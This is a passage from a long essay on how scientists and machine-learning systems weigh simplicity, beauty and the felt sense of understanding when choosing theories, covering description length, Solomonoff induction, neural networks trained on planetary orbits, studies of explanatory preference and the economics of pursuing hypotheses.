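A third approach measures simplicity by the length of a message. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the data in as few bits (zeros and ones) as possible and can use a hypothesis *H* to shorten the message. The principle of minimum description length is to prefer the hypothesis with the smallest total,

*L*(*H*) + *L*(data given *H*)

where *L* is a length in bits. The justification is that any regularity in the data makes a shorter message possible, so the hypothesis that compresses the data most has captured the most regularity.

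Sending the results of ten tosses of a fair coin takes 10 bits, one for each toss. If there are nine heads, the sender can transmit the number of heads, which takes log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits, and then which toss was the tail, which takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The total is 6.8 bits, a saving of 3.2. With five heads, identifying which of the 252 possible arrangements occurred takes about 8 bits, and the total rises to 11.4, so the hypothesis that the coin is biased makes the message longer than treating the coin as fair.

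A saving of 3.2 bits corresponds to odds of 2<sup>3.2</sup>, or about 9.3 to 1, which matches the Bayesian answer because a message length *L* always corresponds to a probability of 2<sup>−L</sup>. MacKay concludes that description length has no apparent advantage over working with probabilities directly, though he finds it helpful for thinking about priors. It does make the trick with the forged coin easier to see through, because anyone who announces a bias of exactly 0.9 after the tosses still needs bits to transmit the 0.9. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, in *Bayes Not Bust*, use a closely related measure, minimum message length, in their reply to the sub-family problem.

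In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff extended the idea to every hypothesis that a computer can express. He imagined feeding random coin flips to a universal computer, one that can run any program, and asked how likely its output was to begin with a given string *x*. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula as

*M*(*x*) = sum of 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup> over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

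where ℓ(*p*) is the length of the program in bits. A program of 20 bits contributes 1,024 times as much as one of 30 bits, because each extra bit halves the chance that random flips will produce it. To predict whether the next bit is 1, one divides *M*(*x* followed by 1) by *M*(*x*). *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends this prior as doing justice to both Occam and Epicurus, the Greek philosopher who advised keeping every explanation that fits. The sum includes all such explanations but gives the short ones more weight.

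Nobody can calculate *M*(*x*) exactly, because some programs run for a very long time before printing anything, others run forever, and no general method can tell them apart. One can only approximate the sum by running more programs for longer.

### Which language to count in

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Solomonoff's defenders rely on a theorem, which *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) calls the invariance theorem, to limit the damage. If *C*<sub>U</sub>(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* on the universal machine *U*, then for any other universal machine *V*,

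|*C*<sub>U</sub>(*x*) − *C*<sub>V</sub>(*x*)| ≤ *c*

where the constant *c* depends on the two machines but not on *x*. The reason is that one can always write a translator from one language to the other and put it at the front of the program, so no description need grow by more than the translator's length.

The constant *c* is a number of bits, so even a modest value can have a large effect. If *c* is 100, the choice of machine can change the weight of a hypothesis by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Data can overcome this advantage. Each observation that is twice as probable under a rival hypothesis removes one bit, so a hundred of them remove it all. Someone tossing coins could collect that many in an afternoon, but an astronomer in 1543 could not.

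The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same problem for ordinary language in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). In one version, an emerald is "grue" if someone first examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for emeralds dug up in 2031.

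Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words one starts with. If one starts with "green" and "blue", "grue" is more complicated because its definition mentions a date. But suppose someone grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. They would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date. Similarly, which curve through the three points is simplest depends on the quantity one measures. If one measures *z* = *y* − *x*(*x*−1)(*x*−2) instead of *y*, the wavy curve with *c* = 1 becomes *z* = *x*², and the plain parabola becomes the complicated one.

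The Bayesian penalty for flexibility cannot decide between the two emerald hypotheses, because neither has adjustable parameters and both predicted every past observation with certainty. Only their prior probabilities differ. Goodman's solution was to favour words that people have already used in many successful predictions. That seems a sound policy, but it makes the measure of simplicity depend on the history of a language.

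One argument that this does not bring taste back is that the prior is only a starting point. Different versions of Solomonoff's prior converge as data accumulate, and examining emeralds in 2031 will settle whether they are green or grue. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that nobody can compute the exact prior, and that computable approximations do not always converge. It concludes that the theory does not supply a universal prior for science. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, also criticises the claim that the theory provides a foundation for Occam's razor. He contrasts that claim with the more usual Bayesian view that inductive reasoning is justified only relative to one's starting assumptions.

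Even where convergence holds, it comes too late for many of the choices that concern Patel, and it cannot help scientists choose between theories that predict the same result for every possible observation, such as Lorentz's completed theory and Einstein's.

Choosing a prior or a programming language requires something narrower than taste, because the choice is an explicit assumption that other people can inspect, change, and test on problems whose answers they already know. A statistician who has seen thousands of coins can use that record, rather than intuition, to defend the assumption that a coin's probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. Assumptions are harder to defend when there is no comparable record.

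Testing new predictions offers a way round the difficulty. *Why Can't We Hypothesize After the Fact?* points out that a perfect judge of simplicity could wait for all the data and then pick the best theory. People cannot weigh complexity that precisely, so it makes sense to propose a theory first and see whether it predicts observations that weren't used to build it. Most theories that fit by luck will fail this test. A commenter on the post suspects that the real problem is how people search, since they start from one idea and adjust it step by step instead of sampling every idea that fits. Machines that learn by small adjustments might have the same problem.

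### Searching for short formulas

Some software already makes the trade-off between fit and simplicity explicit. In symbolic regression, a program builds formulas out of basic operations such as multiplication and square roots, alters them piece by piece, and keeps the ones with the best scores. A typical score, where lower is better, is

score = error + λ × length

The number λ sets how much error each extra symbol must remove to be worth including. For example, suppose the program is looking for a formula that gives the length of a planet's year, *T*, from its distance from the Sun, *a*, and we judge the formulas on Jupiter alone. If Earth's distance and year are each set to 1, Jupiter's *a* is 5.20 and its *T* is 11.86.

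| Formula for *T* | Symbols | Error in years | Score, λ = 3 | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 6.66 | **9.66** | 6.76 | 6.6601 |
| *a* × √*a* | 4 | 0.002 | 12.002 | **0.402** | 0.0024 |
| A 12-symbol formula fitted to give 11.86 | 12 | 0 | 36 | 1.2 | **0.0012** |

The middle formula, Kepler's third law, is selected when λ is 0.1. A much larger λ selects a formula that is badly wrong, and a much smaller one selects a formula that fits the rounding in the measurements. Some programs avoid fixing λ by listing the best formula they find at each length and leaving the choice to the user. The user also chooses the basic operations. Without a square root among them, Kepler's law would take more symbols to write, so Goodman's problem arises here too.

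A short formula that fits well can still be a fluke. Bode's rule for the distances of the planets would have scored very well until Neptune was discovered in 1846. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) review programs such as PySR and AI Feynman, which now produce candidate formulas quickly, in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. They warn that these programs do not check whether a formula follows from established theory, so somebody still has to separate the meaningful formulas from those that merely fit.

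Symbolic regression works best when scientists can give the program a lot of information in advance. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) describes a neural network trained on 30 years of real data about the Sun, the planets and their large moons. The researchers designed one part of the network to represent the force between each pair of bodies. They then used symbolic regression to turn that part into an equation, which was Newton's law of gravity, without having to supply the masses. But they had already built in the idea that bodies move because forces act between them, which was itself one of Newton's major insights.

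### From Ptolemy to Copernicus by small steps

Most neural networks, including language models, learn by gradient descent. The training procedure calculates which small change to the network's internal numbers would reduce its error fastest, makes that change, and repeats. In his conversation with Nielsen, Patel doubted that this method could arrive at Copernicus's system. He imagined people inventing deep learning before modern astronomy and, in 1500, training a network on the movements of the planets. Researchers who looked inside it might find one epicycle after another, and further training would only add more. To reach Copernicus's system, the network would have to swap the positions of the Earth and the Sun, which would not immediately make it more accurate.

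Nielsen replied that people have barely begun to learn what they can do with such models. They could take a complicated model that predicts well and keep looking for simpler versions, for example one that keeps most of the accuracy with much less machinery. The complicated model would then be a step toward a simpler one. Patel granted that this might remove the less useful epicycles but still did not see how it would make the exchange. Nielsen's other example was Einstein's route to general relativity. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light, so Einstein knew that the old theory had to be replaced. He reached the new one through several ugly intermediate versions.

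Patel's objection combines two problems. The first is whether the score favours Copernicus's theory. A score that measures only error may not, but MacKay's reasoning suggests that a score that penalises coincidences would. The second is whether the search can find the theory. Gradient descent can get stuck if every small step towards the better theory makes the score worse, even if the theory itself scores well. Symbolic regression can replace a whole piece of a formula at once, and researchers can start many searches from different places, so the second problem is partly one of engineering.

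In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) had already tried something close to Patel's thought experiment. They trained a network called SciNet on the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth, using 3,665 simulated weekly observations from Copernicus's lifetime. The network had to compress the first observation into two numbers and predict the later angles from them. The researchers allowed it only to add a constant to each number from one week to the next.

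Measured from the Sun, the angles of Mars and the Earth both grow at a constant rate, but the angle of Mars measured from the Earth does not, because Mars sometimes appears to reverse direction. SciNet stored combinations of the two Sun-centred angles, although its training data contained only angles seen from the Earth. So gradient descent can find a Copernican description if researchers require the stored quantities to change by a simple rule, much as Nielsen proposed.

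The simulation made this easier than it was for Copernicus, because it moved both planets in perfect circles at constant speeds. The real Mars gets more than 10 degrees ahead of or behind where steady motion would put it. A network allowed only to add constants could not describe that, and Kepler had to abandon the same restriction to find his ellipses. A simplicity requirement that leads to Copernicus's model can therefore make Kepler's harder to find. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeated the test with a different system but kept the assumption that the hidden quantities change uniformly.

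### A model trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network could get from Kepler's laws to Newton's without such help. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for systems it had not seen accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

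Many different internal procedures could produce such predictions, so the researchers tested how the model behaved on a new task. If it had learned something like Newton's mechanics, then a little further training should be enough for it to work out the force on a planet. They gave it the true forces at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our own solar system and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. Next they trained it on the strength of the force in a larger set of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its answers. Newton's law is

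*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of systems, the search returned *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which the distance does not appear at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas, none of them Newton's. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

Symbolic regression returns a short formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule, so the cosines in these odd formulas may not correspond to anything inside the network. Another objection is that the force depends on the planet's own mass, which its path reveals almost nothing about. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two true force values from each test system in the further training. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion,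 and again did not recover Newton's law. Their broader conclusion, that the model relied on piecemeal rules of thumb that did not carry over to a new task, is better supported. It is weak evidence about a large language model trained on Newton's work, since this model had only 109 million adjustable numbers and was trained only on orbits.

The model was extremely accurate on new data of the same kind but failed when the task changed, which illustrates the limit of Akaike's guarantee. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* claims in its title that such networks already favour simplicity. That may be true, but the result suggests that what is simple for a network to compute need not be simple to a physicist.

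Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to specific design choices. The original model treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and began training with no information about which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Even after training, it had learned only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

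That was enough for a network to learn Kepler's geometry but not Newton's forces. With the past 100 positions available, the network's internal activity encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. The researchers then let it see only the two latest positions. The pattern reversed, and now the force was there almost perfectly. Two positions are enough in Newton's mechanics because, over a short time step Δ*t*,

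next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

and gravity fixes the acceleration. A network that cannot see the rest of the orbit has no ellipse to continue, so it has to compute something like the force.

This supports Nielsen's view that the right constraint can push a model towards a deeper explanation. But Liu and colleagues found the force only because they knew to look for it, and they only speculate that the Newtonian network would work better in unfamiliar situations. They also knew from Newton's laws that two positions would be enough. Researchers studying a system whose laws nobody knows would have to try different constraints and compare the results. Comparing them by prediction error would have been misleading here, because the network that fitted ellipses made more accurate forecasts.

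## Whether the feeling of a good explanation tracks truth

Scientists usually judge a theory by whether it feels right or seems beautiful, rather than by calculating a penalty for complexity, and they may do so before anyone has tested it. The philosopher McAllister (1989), in *Truth and Beauty in Scientific Reason*, quotes Paul Dirac, a founder of quantum mechanics, who thought it more important for equations to be beautiful than to fit experiment. Lorentz was more careful. He said that every lover of the beautiful must wish Einstein's general relativity to be true, without claiming that its beauty made it true.

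### Poincaré's sieve

The best-known account of what this feeling does is in Poincaré's *L'Invention Mathématique*. He spent fifteen days trying to prove that a certain class of functions could not exist, then one sleepless night he established that some of them did. Later, as he stepped onto an omnibus, he suddenly saw that the transformations he had used to define these functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt perfectly certain, went on with his conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

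Poincaré explained such moments as follows:

1. A period of conscious work sets certain ideas in motion.
2. The unconscious mind combines these ideas blindly and in great numbers.
3. Nearly all the combinations leave the mathematician's sense of beauty unmoved, so they never become conscious.
4. The few harmonious ones do become conscious. They also tend to be useful, because harmony lets the mind grasp the whole at once and suggests a general law.

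Poincaré called this aesthetic sense a "delicate sieve". He admitted that his explanation was only a hypothesis, but one observation supported it. Some of his sudden ideas turned out to be false, and nearly all of these would have been elegant if true. This is good evidence that the sieve selects for elegance, but it also shows that the sieve lets false ideas through. Poincaré noted that his feeling of certainty was just as vivid when an idea was false. He found out which ideas were true by trying to prove them.

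The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made a more general claim in the 1950s and 1960s. He argued that all scientific work depends on tacit knowledge, which he summed up by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to tip over steers towards that side, and the curve needed to stay upright follows a rule:

curvature = *g* × tan θ ÷ *v*²

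where θ is the angle of tilt, *v* is the speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the curve should be a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, though they all roughly obey it. Polanyi thought that scientists learn to judge problems and evidence in a similar way, by working alongside people who already can, much as Nielsen benefited from Milburn's taste. But a physicist can write down the cyclist's rule, so the fact that people cannot state what they know does not show that nobody could.

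Laboratory experiments confirm that people learn without noticing. *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (Trout, 2002) describes studies in which participants spent several days listening to words spoken by several people. They thought they were learning the words. Afterwards they recognised words faster and with fewer errors when the same people spoke them, so they had also learned the voices, without any feeling of insight.

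### How success makes theories beautiful

If scientists' sense of beauty carries information about truth, they must have got that information somewhere. McAllister (1996), in *Beauty and Revolution in Science*, proposes that scientific communities learn it from the record of past theories. For any feature *P* that a theory might have,

aesthetic value of *P* ∝ empirical success of current and recent theories that have *P*

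He calls this process the aesthetic induction. The features include kinds of symmetry, whether one can visualise what the theory describes, and whether the theory fits a general outlook such as determinism. Scientists mostly learn these preferences without noticing.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a taste would lag behind events. Suppose a community values each style of theory by the average success of its last ten examples, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten theories that people can visualise have scored 0.9 each, and ten abstract ones have scored 0.3 each. Then the pattern reverses, and new abstract theories score 0.9 while new visualisable ones score 0.3. After one new theory of each kind, the averages are 0.84 for the visualisable style and 0.36 for the abstract style. The averages become equal only after five new theories of each kind, and until then the community prefers the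 style that now does worse.

The aesthetic induction predicts that in normal periods, scientists who follow beauty and scientists who follow the data choose the same theory, because new successful theories resemble the old ones. In a revolution, the most successful new theories have unfamiliar features and look ugly, so the community splits. McAllister describes such a split over quantum theory, which gave up both determinism and the attempt to picture what happens inside an atom. Planck and Einstein held to the older standards, while Niels Bohr and his allies put success with the data first. As the performance gap between the new and old theories grows, the holdouts gradually give way, and scientists eventually come to find the new style beautiful. McAllister compares this with architecture, where the first designs to exploit materials such as iron often looked unattractive to people used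 to older forms.

On this view, the revolution began with Kepler's ellipses and not with Copernicus, who returned to the uniform circular motion that astronomers already admired. This fits Brahe's praise of Copernicus for getting rid of the equant. The quantum case is less clear, because Einstein's attachment to determinism may have been a belief about the world, for which he had reasons, rather than a taste. If any long-held belief can count as aesthetic, the theory becomes hard to refute.

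McAllister sees little evidence that scientists in any field have yet found aesthetic features that go with success, and thinks the benefits would be obvious if they had. He defends the aesthetic induction on the ground that, if such features exist, it is at least as likely to find them as any other method. But a community has few major theories to learn from, and it can learn the wrong lesson. John Dalton, the founder of modern atomic theory, assumed that atoms combine in the simplest ratios, so he took water to contain one hydrogen atom for each oxygen atom. About 8 grams of oxygen combine with 1 gram of hydrogen, so his assumption implied that an oxygen atom is 8 times as heavy as a hydrogen atom. Water actually has two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom, so an oxygen atom is about 16 times as heavy.

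In 2021, the sociologist Brandon Vaidyanathan and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 physicists and biologists in India, Italy, Britain and the United States, and found that experiences of beauty were common in their work. In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2015), Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians each to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how well 80 adjectives described it. Ratings of beauty and simplicity were almost unrelated, so a formula for simplicity would not reproduce these mathematicians' sense of beauty. Neither survey checked whether the ideas people found beautiful were more often right.

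### One cause or two

Psychologists can run that check on a small scale by giving people explanations whose probabilities are known. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms. Two other diseases each caused a different one of the symptoms, so an alien with both diseases would also have both symptoms. When she gave no information about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent of participants found the single disease the most satisfying explanation.

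She then told 144 other students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50. In one version the other two affected 268 and 280, so if the diseases are independent, about 268 × 280 ÷ 750 = 100 aliens should have both. That makes the two-disease explanation twice as probable as the single disease. The table gives the results for five of her eight versions, each with 18 participants. It also shows the share who would have chosen the single disease if choices had matched the odds, and the share if the simpler explanation had started with a fourfold advantage.

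| Aliens expected to have both other diseases | Chose the single disease | If choices matched the odds | With a fourfold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| 56 | 89% | 47% | 78% |
| 73 | 61% | 41% | 73% |
| 100 | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 504 | 39% | 9% | 28% |

Across all eight versions, Lombrozo estimated the advantage at about four (95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 6), meaning that the complex explanation had to be about four times as probable as the simple one before people split evenly between them. This figure describes the group, and it assumes that the share of people choosing an explanation reflects how probable they thought it was. That assumption may not hold if each person always picks the explanation they think is likelier.

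In another experiment, 108 participants watched the aliens' test results on a screen instead of reading numbers. When the two-disease explanation was twice as probable, people who had still chosen the single disease estimated that 19 per cent of aliens had it. Those who had chosen two diseases estimated 8 per cent, and the true figure was about 7. Lombrozo argues that committing to the simple explanation distorted the first group's estimates. If scientists are affected in the same way, committing to a satisfying theory could alter their view of the evidence for it.

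The preference almost disappeared when she told people how many aliens had both diseases. When this number was 73, the share choosing the single disease fell from 61 to 17 per cent. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, without giving the number, made much less difference. People seem to use simplicity as a substitute for probabilities they do not have or have not worked out. This is often sensible, since two rare diseases together are usually rarer than one.

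The preference for simple explanations also depends on how causes and effects are connected. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found it strongest when people chose between one cause and two as the explanation for two independent effects. It was modest when they chose between one cause and two joint causes of a single effect, and it reversed in another arrangement. None of these participants were choosing between theories in their own field, so the factor of four should not be applied to physicists.

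### Feeling that one understands

People also misjudge how well they understand an explanation they already have. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and then to write step-by-step explanations of four of them. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, participants' ratings fell after they tried to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, or procedures, such as cooking pasta. This may be because people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works, a possibility discussed in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*.

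Scientists are not immune. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, especially when a model predicts well. They cite Isaac Newton, whom the diarist Samuel Pepys asked in the 1690s which of three results was most likely:

- at least one six when throwing 6 dice (probability 0.665)
- at least two sixes with 12 dice (0.619)
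- at least three sixes with 18 dice (0.597)

Newton correctly calculated that the first was most likely. But he also gave a verbal explanation whose reasoning would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

Trout makes a general case against trusting the sense of understanding. He thinks it is largely a kind of confidence, and that two well-documented biases inflate it. One is overconfidence. When people in a 1977 study gave odds of 100 to 1 (99 per cent) that they were right, they were right 73 per cent of the time. At odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right 85 to 90 per cent of the time. Other researchers have found overconfidence in physicists judging questions in their own field.

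The other is hindsight bias. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, researchers asked people how likely various outcomes were. Three to six months after the trip, 84 per cent remembered their forecasts as better than they had been. Scientists explain most things after learning what happened, so they can easily mistake a story that fits the outcome for one that would have predicted it. Trout worries most that the feeling leads people to stop looking. The physician Galen presumably felt he understood melancholy when he blamed it on black bile.

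These experiments mostly used general-knowledge questions and political forecasts, so they support Trout's case about scientific explanation only indirectly. His historical examples show that false theories can feel right, but he grants that true ones can too, and cites Darwin's satisfaction with natural selection. Whether the feeling is evidence of truth depends on how much more often it accompanies true explanations than false ones, and nobody has measured that.

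Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate explanations are true, and that 80 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones feel right to scientists. Then 40 true and 190 false explanations feel right. An explanation that feels right therefore has about a 17 per cent chance of being true (40 ÷ 230), compared with 5 per cent for the candidates as a whole. With these invented numbers, someone with time to test 230 ideas should test the ones that feel right. But anyone who accepted them all without testing would be wrong about five times out of six.

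### Beauty in particle physics

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Lost in Math* (2018) that her colleagues relied on beauty too heavily and for too long. Her main target is "naturalness", the idea that a good theory should not need very large numbers that almost exactly cancel. The Higgs boson has a mass of about 125 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit of mass and energy). In the standard theory, the square of this mass is the sum of a starting value and corrections from other particles. If the theory stays valid up to about 10<sup>19</sup> GeV, where quantum effects on gravity should matter, the corrections could be around 10<sup>38</sup>. The total must be near 10<sup>4</sup>, so the starting value would have to cancel the corrections to about 34 digits.

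Supersymmetry, which physicists developed in the 1970s, removes most of the problem by giving every known particle a partner whose correction has the opposite sign. This works well only if the partners are not too heavy, and many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva to find them. When Hossenfelder wrote, the collider had found the Higgs boson but none of the partners.

She also argues that calling a cancellation improbable requires knowing which values the constants could have had and how likely each was. Physicists have seen only one universe, so they have no data on either. The Bayesian penalty for coincidences has the same weakness. The key input to a naturalness calculation is therefore a judgement about which numbers need explaining.

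Defenders answer that similar reasoning has worked. In 1974, Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee estimated the mass of the charm quark by requiring a calculated effect to stay small, before anyone had observed the particle. Supersymmetry also had other attractions, including a candidate for dark matter. Its failure to appear at the collider does not rule out every version, and experiments are supposed to test popular ideas. Hossenfelder's criticism of how physicists divided their effort is stronger. Symmetry had served them well for decades, so the aesthetic induction predicts that they would keep expecting to find more symmetry for some time after it stopped helping.

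### Usable theories and trained intuition

The philosopher Henk de Regt replied to Trout that understanding still matters to knowledge. On his pragmatic account, an explanation gives scientists understanding only if it rests on a theory they find intelligible, meaning that they have the skills to use the theory fruitfully. For example, someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see without exact calculation that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules move faster and strike the walls harder and more often.

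This skill differs from the feeling that Trout criticises because one can test it by asking what the person predicts. Trout and de Regt may disagree less than they first appear to, since Trout says in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2005) that de Regt misread him as dismissing understanding altogether. Like the feeling, intelligibility is not a sign of truth, since astronomers used Ptolemy's theory skilfully for centuries. But nobody can develop or test a theory without knowing how to use it, so it makes sense to consider intelligibility when deciding which theories to pursue.

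Others defend intuition itself, at least in experts. The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. In 2009 he and Daniel Kahneman, better known for documenting errors of judgement, agreed that such intuitions should be trusted only when the situation contains regular patterns and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Trout mentions a study in which rigorous, scheduled feedback eliminated overconfidence, but says that scientists rarely get such feedback.

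Some scientists find out quickly whether their hunches are right. Poincaré could check an idea within days by trying to prove it. A chemist who runs three reactions a week can test a hunch about 150 times a year. A particle theorist who began working on supersymmetry in the 1970s had to wait more than thirty years for the Large Hadron Collider. The chemist's sense that a reaction will work therefore deserves some trust, but the theorist has had almost no feedback on the sense that nature must be supersymmetric. The theorist may still have excellent intuition about whether a calculation will work out, which is easy to mistake for intuition about nature.

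### Whether a machine needs the feeling

Poincaré thought that no machine could do a mathematician's work, because the rules for choosing among combinations of ideas are "felt rather than formulated". That was a reasonable inference in 1908, when people had to specify every step a machine took. A neural network can now learn to sort examples by rules that nobody has written down. If the feeling of beauty signals that an idea resembles past successes, a number computed from those successes could give the same signal without any feeling.

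An AI system's score for an explanation would have the same weaknesses as the feeling that an explanation is good. A system that learned from successful theories would lag behind a revolution, as the aesthetic induction does, and it could not learn which fundamental theories are true until it had feedback on them. It would also need a rule for when to stop looking for a better explanation. One advantage of scores is that developers can measure how often high ones turn out to be right and adjust them, at least in fields where answers come quickly. Feelings also motivate people. MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, quotes Poincaré as saying that scientists study nature because they delight in it. For a machine, a reward can supply the motivation to keep working on a problem.

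All of this assumes that the aim is to choose the right theory. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) hold that science also aims at understanding, as many mathematicians say mathematics does. Astronomers know the basic forces that shape galaxies and can run simulations that closely reproduce what telescopes show, but they still want to know which features of a galaxy's history matter and why. Ting and colleagues hold that understanding includes being able to communicate such things so that other people can reconstruct them in their own minds. The physicist Iulia Georgescu argues in *Science Needs Scientists* that AI may make more discoveries, but that understanding them still depends on human investigators.

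A reader of Georgescu's essay asked what human scientists have that another layer of AI, built to apply the discoveries, would lack. If understanding is the skill of using a theory fruitfully, the answer may be nothing. Georgescu's conclusion then also needs the premise that science is for people to understand. Many people would accept that premise, and reasonably, but it is a claim about what is valuable rather than about what machines cannot do. Someone waiting for a vaccine could reasonably care more about whether it works than about whether people understand it. Astronomers once dismissed simulations as not real theory, as Ting and colleagues recall, but now treat them as a legitimate part of what they know.

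Anyone who wants people to understand will sometimes have a reason to prefer one of two theories that predict equally well, because people can learn to use it more easily. An AI system could help choose such theories, but its developers could not train it just by asking people which explanations feel clear. They would do better to copy Rozenblit and Keil and have people write out how the thing being explained works.

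## How hypotheses are chosen for further work

Scientists work on many more hypotheses than they accept, because they have to start testing an idea before they know whether it is right. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who also measured gravity for the US Coast Survey, thought that choosing what to test was mainly a matter of economy, because there are many ideas and each test uses time, energy and money that could have gone to another. *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters* (Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris, 2025) quotes his view that "Economy would override every other consideration". Peirce therefore advised testing a hypothesis early if it took few resources to test, even if it was unlikely, to get it out of the way. In the 1870s he also worked out that a fixed budget should be divided between investigations by moving money to wherever the next dollar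 would achieve most, until it would achieve the same everywhere.

A century later, Larry Laudan separated the "context of acceptance", in which scientists decide what to treat as true, from the "context of pursuit", in which they decide what to work on. He thought they should accept the research tradition that has solved the most important problems so far, but can reasonably pursue whichever one is now solving problems fastest. When Galileo was developing his mechanics, Aristotle's physics still explained far more, but Galileo's was gaining quickly. On Laudan's view, a scientist can rationally accept one theory while working on another that contradicts it. However, a new tradition may progress quickly only because it starts with the easy problems, so its early speed can be a poor guide to its later progress.

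### Probability, value and cost

The rule that could justify looking for Vulcan also ranks ideas if one subtracts the cost:

expected gain = probability of success × value of success − cost

| Idea | Probability | Value | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 0.6 | 10 | 3 | 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3 |
| Unlikely | 0.05 | 200 | 4 | 0.05 × 200 − 4 = 6 |

The unlikely idea is the better one to work on, even though it will fail 19 times out of 20 and researchers should not believe it.

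The cost is usually the easiest number to estimate, because a laboratory knows roughly what its experiments cost. It can estimate the probability from records of similar attempts, but a new kind of theory has no such records, and small errors in the estimate matter. The unlikely idea breaks even at a probability of 0.02, so a scientist who puts the probability at 0.05 expects to gain 6, while one who puts it at 0.01 expects to lose 2. Probably neither could explain why the other is wrong.

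Value is the hardest to estimate, because there is no common unit for comparing a cure, a better telescope and an explanation of why galaxies have spiral arms. If the unlikely idea is worth 100 rather than 200, its expected gain falls to 1 and the likely idea becomes the better choice. Scientists who agree on the formula can therefore still disagree about which idea to pursue. They may also differ in how much risk they can take. A doctoral student with three years of funding might sensibly choose the likely idea, whereas a funding agency that backed twenty independent ideas like the unlikely one would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success.

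The rule also leaves out what scientists gain from a failure. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues, building on the philosopher Rune Nyrup, count three possible outcomes: scientists accept the idea, reject it or remain undecided. In their model,

worth of pursuing an idea = sum over the three outcomes of probability × (value − cost)

Suppose an idea has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, worth 20, and a 70 per cent chance of rejection, worth 4 because it rules something out. In the remaining 20 per cent of cases, nobody learns anything. If pursuing the idea uses resources worth 3 whatever the outcome, the idea is worth 0.1 × 17 + 0.7 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. The simpler formula gives −1. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues think real decisions rest on informed judgement, which they identify with Duhem's good sense, and do not claim that scientists calculate like this. They use the model to work out how a new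 method should change those decisions.

### When ideas outnumber tests

Choosing well matters more when there are more hypotheses to choose from. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year, and one in ten of those available is good. With 12 to choose from, picking at random would find 1 good one on average, and a perfect judge would find 1.2. With 1,000, picking at random would still find 1, but a perfect judge would find 10. A judge who recognises 80 per cent of the good hypotheses, but mistakes 20 per cent of the bad ones for good, would find about 3.

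This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the original twelve. If only 1% of the 1,000 ideas are good, the same fallible judge finds about 0.4 good ones a year, fewer than the laboratory would have found by picking at random from the original twelve.

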